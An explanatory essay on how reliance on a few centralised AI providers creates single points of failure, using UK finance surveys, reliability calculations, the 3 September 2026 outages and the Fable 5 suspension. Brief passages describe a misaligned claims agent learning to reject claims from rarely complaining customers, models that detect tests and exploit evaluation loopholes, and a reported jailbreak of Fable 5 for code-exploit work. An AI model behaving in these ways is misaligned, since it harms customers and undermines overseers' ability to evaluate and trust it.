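# Single points of failure in an economy that runs on centralised AI

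## How an economy comes to run on a few AI systems

An AI model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from data. Most of the leading models run on servers that belong to their developers or to those developers' cloud partners, and customers reach them over a network. This arrangement is called centralised deployment. It lets a bank and a hospital on different continents use the same model at the same time without owning any of the machines, but it also means that both can lose access at once. Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its failure alone is enough to stop the system that contains it. AI researchers and financial regulators now ask whether a model, or the company behind one, could become such a component for a whole economy. The answer depends largely on what systems lie between a business and the model it uses, and on how much the business lets the model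 do.

### What happens when an insurer checks a claim

Suppose a customer reports a dented door to a motor insurer by uploading two photographs and a description. The insurer's claims software, the application, bundles these with the policy terms and an instruction to check the cover and estimate the repair cost. It sends the bundle to a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that offers access to a model. The bundle goes through an API, an interface that lets one program request work from another.

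The provider's software checks the insurer's account and picks a group of machines with spare capacity. Those machines are in a data centre, which the provider may own but often rents from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft. Their specialised chips draw electricity as they hold the model in memory and calculate its response to the claim. The response goes back to the application, which either shows it to a claims handler or acts on it.

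That makes seven layers: application, model, provider, cloud, data centre, chips and power. The insurer controls the first at most. If it bought its claims software from a vendor, it may not know which model the vendor uses, let alone whose cloud that model runs on. Two vendors that look like alternatives may rent from the same cloud company. One company can also occupy several layers, as Google does by developing models, selling access to them and running a cloud. Officials of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) co-chair a group called the AI Consortium. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records a workshop its members held on ways to make the supply chain of hardware, cloud, data and models more transparent. Members also worried that suppliers change their products at short notice and that customers can do little about it.

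All seven layers have to work at the moment of the request. If a data centre loses power, the requests it was serving fail within moments unless other sites can take them. Chip factories are outside this chain because the chips that process today's claims already exist. If a chip factory burns down, the insurer's claims are unaffected that day, but providers can add less capacity next year and are less able to replace hardware that wears out.

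If chips last five years and the existing stock is spread evenly by age, a complete halt in production would remove about a fifth of capacity in the first year. The loss would be smaller if the stock has been growing fast and is mostly young. Growth in demand would probably cause shortages sooner. If demand doubled in a year while capacity stood still, half of it would go unserved, and providers would raise prices or ration access. This would be serious, but slow enough for people to respond while it happens. Losing many data centres while the factories could not replace their chips would be worse, because an outage that would otherwise last weeks could then last for years. The risk is worth taking seriously because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips that AI data centres use.

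### Weights, copies, agents and aims

The model is a very large set of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to produce, explains where the numbers come from. A modern model passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and the numbers are the strengths, or weights, of the connections. During training, the model produces outputs, and an algorithm measures how wrong they are and adjusts the weights a little to make the next outputs better. Nobody writes the finished weights by hand, and researchers still understand poorly how the trained model works internally.

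Once training ends, the provider loads the same weights onto as many groups of chips as it needs, and each group runs its own copy of the model. Copies can give different answers, because they receive different inputs and because providers usually leave some randomness in the choice of words, but their weights are identical. If one server fails, another copy can take over without the insurer noticing. But if the weights contain a flaw, every copy has it, so moving the claim to another server does not help.

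Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run them. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such an open-weight model after release. They raise this mainly as a problem for preventing misuse, but it also makes these models attractive to a business that fears losing access.

A model that only answers questions can do harm only through whoever acts on its answers, but an agent can act directly. The surrounding software carries out the action the model chooses, feeds back the result and prompts it for the next one until the task is done. An insurer's agent might look up the policy, ask a garage for a quote and order the payment. Bengio and colleagues describe agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and consider them riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

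What a system is, in effect, trying to do also matters more when the system is an agent. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what people want. If a developer trains a claims agent to close cases quickly with few complaints, the agent could learn to settle cases well, or it could learn to reject claims from the kind of customer who rarely complains. Either behaviour would score well for a while. Unlike a system that makes an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a photograph, a misaligned agent would keep steering towards the wrong result as circumstances changed.

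Testing before release should catch some of this, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In a speech in November 2026, Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, compared AI agents with human agents who do not share the interests of the principal they act for. According to the summary in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he argued that finance has long dealt with this problem, and he asked for good governance and compliance with existing rules rather than new regulation. The comparison leaves out that AI agents can be copies of the same model, whereas a bank's thousand traders are different people, and one trader's bad motives are no evidence about another's.

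### Why so few suppliers

The first reason is the cost of entry. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of acquiring the data, labour and computing power for a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A provider pays this before serving any customers, and the amount does not depend on how many it attracts. If training costs F, serving one request costs c, and the model answers n requests over its life, the average cost of a request is F/n + c. For illustration, if F is $500 million and n is ten billion, training adds 5 cents to the cost of each request. A rival with an equally good model and a hundredth of the traffic has to recover $5 on each. The rival will not last long unless it has patient investors or a niche whose customers pay more.

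Serving requests also gets cheaper with size. Chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together, because they read the weights from memory once for the whole batch, and a busy provider can fill its batches more easily. Having more customers also makes total demand steadier. If customers' needs vary independently, the fluctuation relative to total demand falls with the square root of the number of customers, so a provider with a hundred times as many similar customers needs about a tenth as much spare capacity relative to its total demand. Cloud companies benefit from the same effect. Chip factories face an especially high entry cost, since a cutting-edge plant costs billions of dollars before it sells anything.

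Customers' choices also concentrate the market. A provider can sell its best model to everyone who will pay, limited only by its computing capacity, so an insurer, for example, has little reason to use the fifth-best model unless it is much cheaper. If most businesses compare the same few products on the same tasks, most will choose the same few. Each choice is sensible on its own, but an insurer considers only its own losses from an outage, not the extra disruption it causes by failing at the same time as its competitors. Economists call this an externality, and it can leave firms collectively more exposed than any of them would choose.

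These forces do not produce a single supplier, because models have different strengths, rivals catch up, and open-weight releases let a business use a model that somebody else paid to train. Among the financial firms surveyed internationally for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The figures add up to 183%, so the average respondent used nearly two of these four. They are not market shares, and a firm that uses OpenAI for claims and Google for writing code has two suppliers but may not have a backup for either. Still, they show an industry with several large suppliers and overlapping customers rather than a monopoly.

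Regulators use some of the same models. In that survey, 48% of them used OpenAI's models, though 24% used no foundation model (a large general model that others build on).

### How much firms already depend on them

Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population does, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate is probably below 10%. The number of users is a poor measure of dependence, however, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would hardly miss it.

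UK finance offers better evidence, because its regulators ask firms what they use AI for, who supplies it and how much it matters. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England published the latest results of its joint survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The table compares them with results from the previous round, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and with the 2022 figures. The 2026 column draws on three accounts of the new survey: DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

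| UK financial firms in the survey | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | above 73% | 73% | 79% |

"Materiality" is the firm's own rating of how much a system matters, for instance to its customers, decisions or solvency. So outside suppliers now provide more than half of the systems that firms rate as most important.

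The survey results are hard to compare across years. In 2024, 118 firms responded; in 2026, 196 did, of whom 105 completed the full questionnaire. Legal 500 cautions that the questions also changed, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. The provider shares are especially hard to compare. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three suppliers and counted the names. The 54% for 2026 is a share of reported relationships with companies that sell model access through an API. Neither figure measures money or volume, so a small trial counts as much as a contract that a whole claims department depends on. The rise since 2022 is too large to be explained by differences in counting, but those differences might explain part of the increase from 44% to 54%.

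Wraight also reports that firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as high-materiality, down from 16% in 2024. Multiplying that by the 53% external share suggests that under 4% of all reported systems are both external and highly material, compared with between 5% and 6% in 2024. Most of the systems firms have added are minor. The number of important external systems still rose by more than half, because firms reported more high-materiality systems and a larger share of those were external. Some of that increase will reflect the larger number of respondents.

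Firms are relying more on outsiders partly because they are moving from AI models they can build themselves to models they have to buy. In 2024 the most common type was gradient boosting, at 32% of reported uses. This technique combines many small decision trees, and a bank can train such a model on its own data with modest equipment. Foundation models made up 17%. By 2026 generative AI, which produces text, images or code and nearly always rests on a foundation model, accounted for 56% of reported systems. Foundation models and generative AI are not identical categories, but the direction of the change is clear.

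Firms also know less about the AI systems they buy than the ones they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of systems they had developed themselves, while 24% claimed it of third-party systems. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, reports that many firms described their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, and that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. This dependence is concentrated in large institutions. Ten respondents held 43% of the reported systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones, so trouble at a popular provider would affect some of the biggest firms first.

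Of these firms, 40% now rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years. The second figure is a forecast of how concerned firms will be. They have no special knowledge of how often providers will fail, though they do know their own plans to buy more from them.

### Help with the work, or doing the work

Whether an AI outage stops a business depends on whether the AI was assisting a person or doing the job alone. An insurance handler who decides claims using a model's draft assessments can still work without the model, though more slowly, but if an agent settles small claims without human review, an outage stops those settlements.

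UK finance is still mostly in the first position. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents of some kind. The same percentage used them for decision support, 46% had agents that carry out actions within set rules, and 22% had agents that work with some autonomy but need a person's approval for certain steps. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents that start and finish tasks with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the coming year. The situation abroad is similar. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of firms were experimenting with agents, but the Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes efficiency gains so far, with business models largely unchanged.

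The 2% is less reassuring than it looks, because rule-bound execution is also delegated work, and nearly half the firms have it. An agent that may only pay claims under £500 on a fixed checklist has hardly any autonomy. But if it handles most small claims and the insurer has moved the staff who used to do so, the insurer would struggle to process those claims without it. Autonomy affects how much damage a misbehaving system could do before someone notices, but the survey's categories do not measure how badly a firm would miss the system.

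### How the International AI Safety Report treats the risk

In its section on market concentration and single points of failure, the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) argued that a few companies dominate general-purpose AI. If organisations in critical sectors such as finance and healthcare all rely on a small number of systems, it said, a bug or vulnerability in one could cause widespread simultaneous failures. It classed this as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from wide deployment across society rather than from any one user's bad intentions.

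The second edition, from February 2026, has no section of that name. Its chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as other subjects the earlier edition addressed. They do not report that concentration has eased, and the UK figures suggest the opposite. The new edition gives more space to a related risk, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas.

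Financial regulators, meanwhile, still have the original concern. The UK Treasury has designated four cloud companies for supervision as critical third parties. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, gave a reason similar to the 2025 edition's: when thousands of firms share the same providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

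## What a single point of failure is, and why backups can fail together

A provider is a single point of failure if its failure alone would stop the system. Being shared by thousands of firms does not by itself make it one. Whether the system would stop depends on what it has to keep doing and how long it can pause. A two-hour outage stops a call centre that answers customers with a chatbot, but hardly matters to an insurer that has until Friday to settle a claim. A two-week outage would matter to the insurer too.

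In reliability engineering, a cut set is a group of components whose joint failure stops the system, and a single point of failure is a cut set with one member. For an insurer's claims agent with no fallback, each of the seven layers from application to power is a single point of failure. If each layer works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the agent works 0.999⁷, or 99.3%, of the time, so it is down for about 61 hours a year.

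Luke Kehoe, an analyst at the internet-measurement company Ookla, called AI "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone". In Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), he explains that firms take on the AI provider's own faults as well as the cloud company's. A second AI provider helps with the AI provider's own faults, because both providers then have to fail before the work stops. However, anything the two providers share is still a single point of failure.

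### Five providers in one building

Market concentration is different from having a single point of failure. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Five providers with 20% each score 2,000. A market in which one provider has 80% and four rivals have 5% each scores 6,500, so it is far more concentrated. But if the five equal providers all rent machines in the same data centre and the building loses power, every customer loses service. In the more concentrated market, customers whose software can switch to a rival within minutes would barely notice the dominant provider's failure, as long as the rivals have enough spare capacity.

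That last condition is hard to meet, because the four rivals together normally serve a fifth of the market and would suddenly have to serve all of it. Few companies keep four-fifths of their hardware idle. So a dominant provider is likely to be a single point of failure unless customers can run an open-weight model themselves or put off most of their work.

The shared building is an example of common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail and backups fail along with what they back up. The cause need not be a piece of equipment, since two models may make the same error or a government may order both switched off. Common-cause failure can also happen inside one company. In late 2024 OpenAI ran its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed together, so losing one should have mattered little. But the company then installed a new monitoring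 service across them. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, thousands of machines began making heavy requests to the software that coordinates each cluster. Most of the large clusters failed together, and nearly everything OpenAI offered was down for four hours.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. The coding tool Cursor, which relies on several companies' models, had problems on 3 September 2026. Cursor said this was because two of those models, Grok and Claude, had failed, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Preventing a repeat of failures with a common cause requires services to stop sharing the thing that failed, whereas with a cascade it can be enough to let the dependent service keep running in a reduced form.

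Systemic risk depends on the size and nature of the damage, not on how the parts are arranged. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term to finance. They look for large-scale harm, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections that let a failure spread unpredictably. A single point of failure in a system that nobody needs much poses no such risk. Conversely, hundreds of banks with similar loans can fail in the same year even if none of them is critical.

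Hacker and colleagues also distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the synchronised failure of several, and they associate single points of failure with the one-model case. But if five providers shared one data centre, that data centre would be a single point of failure, even though an outage there would fit better under several models failing together. The number of models in use is therefore a poor guide to how many independent ways there are of getting the work done.

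### What a second provider buys

Engineers have a simple way to put numbers on shared causes, the beta-factor model, which they developed in the 1970s for backup systems in nuclear plants. Suppose each of n providers is down a fraction p of the time, and a share β of that downtime comes from a cause that hits all of them at once. Each provider's downtime then consists of a shared part, βp, and a part of its own, (1−β)p. All of them are down when the shared cause strikes, or when their own failures happen to coincide. If those separate failures are independent, the chance that they coincide is their product, so

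all down ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ

The result is approximate because a coincidence can occur while the shared cause is already at work, and the sum counts that time twice. For small p this hardly matters. With p at 1%, the time each year when every provider is down comes out as follows:

| Providers | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88 hours | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| Two | 53 minutes | 1.7 hours | 9.5 hours |
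| Three | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours |

Two independent providers would both be down for only 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of their downtime has a common cause, that time is nearly eleven times as long. A second provider is still worth having because it removes almost nine-tenths of the downtime, but a third provider saves only another 42 minutes a year. Even a hundred providers would not bring the total below the 8.8 hours of downtime that has a common cause (βp). If only 1% of downtime had a common cause (β = 1%), which would be very hard to detect, the time when both of two providers are down would still roughly double.

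The 1% figure is a round number between how often OpenAI has any kind of trouble and how often it loses service completely. The monitoring service IsDown, as cited in IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?*, counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October 2026, with a median length of just under two hours. If each had lasted two hours and none had overlapped, OpenAI would have had some kind of trouble about 4% of the time. But IsDown rated 44 of the 45 as minor, and a complete loss of service is much rarer.

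β is harder to estimate because it depends on suppliers that customers often cannot see. For example, OpenAI (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025 a networking supplier's faulty configuration kept some users out of the ChatGPT website for about three hours, while the phone apps and the API kept working. An employee using ChatGPT in a browser could have lost access while her company's automated systems continued to run through the API.

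In July 2026 OpenAI had a run of incidents that began with infrastructure maintenance. On the 19th, maintenance cut capacity in one region, but the backup worked as intended, and OpenAI restored service within an hour by sending traffic elsewhere (OpenAI, 2026). Two days later, a supplier's unintended maintenance both disrupted the database behind logins and reduced its backup capacity. The models kept running and users who had already signed in could continue, but some new users could not log in (OpenAI, 2026). If a rival AI company used the same supplier, such a mistake could affect the rival too.

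The biggest cloud companies are an obvious potential source of shared failures. On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services had a failure involving DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on. Nine days later, Microsoft's Azure had a failure in Front Door, which directs incoming web traffic. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) cites both as cases where cloud faults quickly became visible to AI users. Such an outage could affect two AI providers on the same cloud at once, although either would avoid it if it also ran elsewhere and could move its traffic in time.

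The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause hits every provider. A real one might hit only two out of five, and the choice of a third provider would then matter a lot. The model also assumes that switching always works. If one switch in twenty fails and the customer has to wait for its usual provider to return, that adds about 4.4 hours of downtime a year at p = 1%, no matter how independent the providers are.

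### When the backup is overwhelmed

The formula also leaves out what users do. When a service fails, many of its users try another one, and the extra demand can bring that one down as well, even if the two companies don't share a supplier.

Suppose two providers of equal size each normally use a fraction u of their capacity. If one fails and a share s of its users move to the other, the survivor's load rises to u(1+s) of its capacity, and it can serve everyone only if that is at most 1. A survivor that was running at 70% of capacity could take about 43% of the failed provider's users. To take them all, each provider would normally have to run at no more than half capacity, which is expensive because the idle chips still have to be paid for. With five equal providers, the remaining four could absorb all the displaced users if each normally ran at 80% of capacity. Adding providers therefore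 protects better against overload than against a common cause of failure, as long as the displaced users spread out. They may well not spread out, since most would probably try the best-known alternative.

Retries make an overload worse. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 110. It turns ten away, and the customers' software sends those ten again a second later, so the service then receives 120, then 130. After a minute, 600 requests are waiting. Even if new demand drops to 90 a second, the backlog takes another minute to clear, and in practice it may take longer because servers also process requests whose senders have given up.

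Few cases in AI are well documented. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes a morning when ChatGPT and Claude were both down and Perplexity, an AI search service, ran out of capacity after a surge in requests. The surge may have come from users of the other two services, but the article gives no evidence of its source. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT* describes an outage in which a database failed at about 3:30 a.m. and recovered within an hour, but problems continued until after 7 a.m. Web servers kept failing their automatic health checks and restarting, which left too few to handle the traffic. At the time, OpenAI's staff blamed the problem on users retrying, but a fix to the health checks ended it.

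A service can be overloaded without extra users. On 14 July 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI sent web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, which failed for 40 minutes while machines elsewhere had spare capacity (OpenAI, 2026).

The incident of 23 July was longer and more unusual. A supplier's maintenance system extended routine work to network devices it should have excluded, and traffic in and out of one region failed. After service began to recover, the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a network with traffic, came on in other regions and dropped legitimate requests. Full recovery took nearly seven hours from the start. OpenAI (2026) does not identify what triggered the defences. A rush of returning traffic can look like an attack, so it may have triggered them, but this is unconfirmed.

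### 3 September 2026

One morning in September 2026, three of the best-known AI services failed within an hour and a half. Outages at one service are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). The times below are in Pacific Time and come mainly from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

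| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, also known as xAI) | about 6:30 am | 10:05 am | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 am | Routing error fixed at 8:17 am; further errors later | Routing error |

Even the length of the overlap is uncertain. OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes, but Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, used the companies' incident records to count 93 minutes during which all three had problems. That count runs from 7:43 to 9:16 and is correct only if OpenAI was still having problems when Claude recovered. ITPro says OpenAI's incident ended at 9:15, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026)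 says 9:55. A customer's log supports the later time. At 9:34, Duke University's *AI* (2026), a status page for its staff and students, listed Claude as restored and OpenAI as still recovering. The 93-minute figure is probably right, though not every user had problems throughout.

The best lead on a shared cause is SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its machines, without naming them. Anthropic is one company that rents them, and ITPro reported in May that it had agreed to take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Claude and Grok also failed within minutes of each other. Anthropic's trouble affected some models more than others, as one might expect if it had lost one site while its machines at Amazon, Google and elsewhere kept running.

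This is suggestive, but Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether its problem had anything to do with SpaceXAI's data centre. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs mostly on other machines. A single fault could then have stopped both only by affecting something the two sets of machines share, such as a power supply or a network connection. That is possible, and SpaceXAI's brief apology does not rule it out.

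OpenAI's outage is harder to connect to the others. ITPro found no reported downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally. This counts against the simplest explanation, a failure at a shared cloud or network supplier. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok swamped ChatGPT. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others', and the incident of 14 July shows that routing and overload can be closely connected. But in July the bad routing caused the overload, and nobody has published evidence that an influx of users caused the routing error in September.

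The overlap could also have been chance, though that explanation is not very satisfying. If Memphis accounts for both Claude and Grok, only OpenAI's timing needs explaining. Claude and Grok were down together for about two and three-quarter hours, so a two-hour OpenAI incident would have overlapped with theirs if it had started at any point in a span of nearly five hours. At IsDown's rate of one incident every two days, the odds of that are about one in ten. Most of those incidents were minor, though. With one major outage every 90 days, the odds drop to about one in 450, but that rate is little better than a guess because IsDown counted only one major outage, probably the one on 3 September itself. Outages probably also cluster in American working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, which would make a coincidence more likely.

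Some reports listed Google's Gemini as a fourth failure. Users complained about Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no Gemini incident for that day in Google's service history. Some of the complaints may have come from people who turned to Gemini because the others were down.

Whatever the cause, a business whose only plan was to switch among Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had no working service to switch to for at least half an hour. One that had set up automatic switching to Gemini or to a model on its own machines could probably have kept working. Ticong points out that many applications are tied to one company's API and cannot switch until engineers reroute them, and by then an outage of this length may be over.

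### Are major outages becoming more common?

Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting website Downdetector, studied 471 days of American user reports, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with a day counted twice if two services failed.

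Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days, and so for most of the eightfold rise in a year. It received hardly any reports until the middle of July 2025, so about 40% of the days used to calculate its median had almost none. Once millions more people were using it, a fairly ordinary bad day could exceed ten times that low median. Without Claude, the count still rises from six at most to twelve, but these numbers are so small that a few unlucky weeks could explain the increase.

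The measure undercounts serious outages at services that are already popular. ChatGPT had four of the five largest days in the data, including one in December 2025 with about 68,000 reports, yet only two of the 51 disruption days in early 2026. It gets so many complaints on a normal day that a serious outage may not produce ten times the usual number. Ookla's count is therefore stronger evidence that more people now notice when AI services fail than that the services fail more often.

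Outages have continued since. OpenAI had problems with ChatGPT, Codex and its APIs on 20 October 2026. Another incident two days later lasted several hours and affected users in India, Japan and South Korea. On 11 November, a problem with logins and several ChatGPT features lasted about ten hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*. The same article cites another monitoring service, Pulsetic, which counted more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November. IsDown had counted 45 across all of OpenAI over a similar length of time, so the totals depend heavily on the definition of an incident.

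UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) reports that errors affected ChatGPT conversations and tasks in the cloud version of Codex on 25 November. More failures followed on 30 November and 1 December. The first fault on 1 December was a small one in the pages where API customers check their usage. ChatGPT was working, but according to IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?*, more than 80% of the problem reports on Downdetector at the time were about ChatGPT.

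## Models switched off by order or by choice

OpenAI's outages ended because its engineers worked to restore service. A customer can also lose a working model because the provider or a government decides to cut off access. Such a withdrawal differs from an outage in how long it lasts, what customers can do about it and when it is likely to happen.

A withdrawal lasts until someone reverses the decision, which may never happen. Average downtime doesn't show how long each outage lasts. An 18-day withdrawal once every ten years averages 43 hours a year, about half the 88 hours that a provider with 1% downtime loses to ordinary faults. But an insurer can delay its claims for two hours on 44 separate occasions much more easily than for 18 days in a row.

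Customers cannot restore a withdrawn model themselves. Sending requests to another region does not help, because the decision to withdraw it applies to every copy. Customers can switch to something else or try to persuade whoever made the decision to reverse it.

A deliberate shutdown may also be more likely than an accidental failure to come when customers need the service most, because a war or a wave of cyberattacks is a likely reason to cut off access. For example, a company under attack could lose its AI security tools because a government fears that the attackers are using the same model.

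### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model for general use from a class it calls Mythos. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered this kind of model too disruptive to offer to more than a handful of organisations. Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking. A few trusted organisations received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to find and fix weaknesses in software.

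At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

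Checking nationality is hard because a provider sees accounts, and one account can serve many people. An insurer might use a single account for hundreds of claims handlers, some of them foreign. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. National Law Review (2026) adds that companies may need controls on internal tools and agents that automatically pass requests to a restricted model.

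The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the directive was necessary. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to do work that its safeguards should have blocked. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the directive and had 90 minutes to comply. Amodei argued his case in several calls with officials, but it is unclear how many came before the directive.

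There is more evidence on the technical question, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is closer to what an attacker wants. However, every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

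If those tests are right, the bypass was real but gave attackers nothing new. The government can still argue that it had to decide before the two-week review, and that a narrow bypass may be the first sign of a broader one. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities eventually.

The government restored access in stages, first letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after the directive. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had only a promise that access would follow as quickly as possible. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including giving officials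 earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and most businesses that had adopted Fable 5 could go back to whatever they had been using on 8 June. The British MP Al Carns noted that hospitals and companies in the UK were already using Fable 5, but three days is too short to reorganise a claims department around a model, let alone move the staff elsewhere. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a government switched off a model that firms had spent a year building on, or all of a provider's models at once.

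National Law Review was particularly concerned about software that automatically adopts a provider's newest model. Such software could have stopped working even if nobody at the company had chosen Fable 5. Organisations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence probably lost the most, because Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding software vulnerabilities. Even customers with a substitute could not always use it immediately. National Law Review advised companies to check their validation procedures, promises to customers and industry rules before moving work to another model, so a bank might have had a working alternative that it had not yet approved.

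The case shows that a government can cut off worldwide access to a leading model in one evening. It was the first known time that the US had used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review, so few customers are likely to have planned for it.

### Withdrawals with notice

Users of the coding tool Cursor had about eleven weeks' warning that they might lose OpenAI's models. Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. The company said Musk's companies had broken its terms before and it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to them.

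Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express's *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, but Cursor did offer Claude and several other models. Users could also have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts, though this would not have covered some features, including autocomplete and background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

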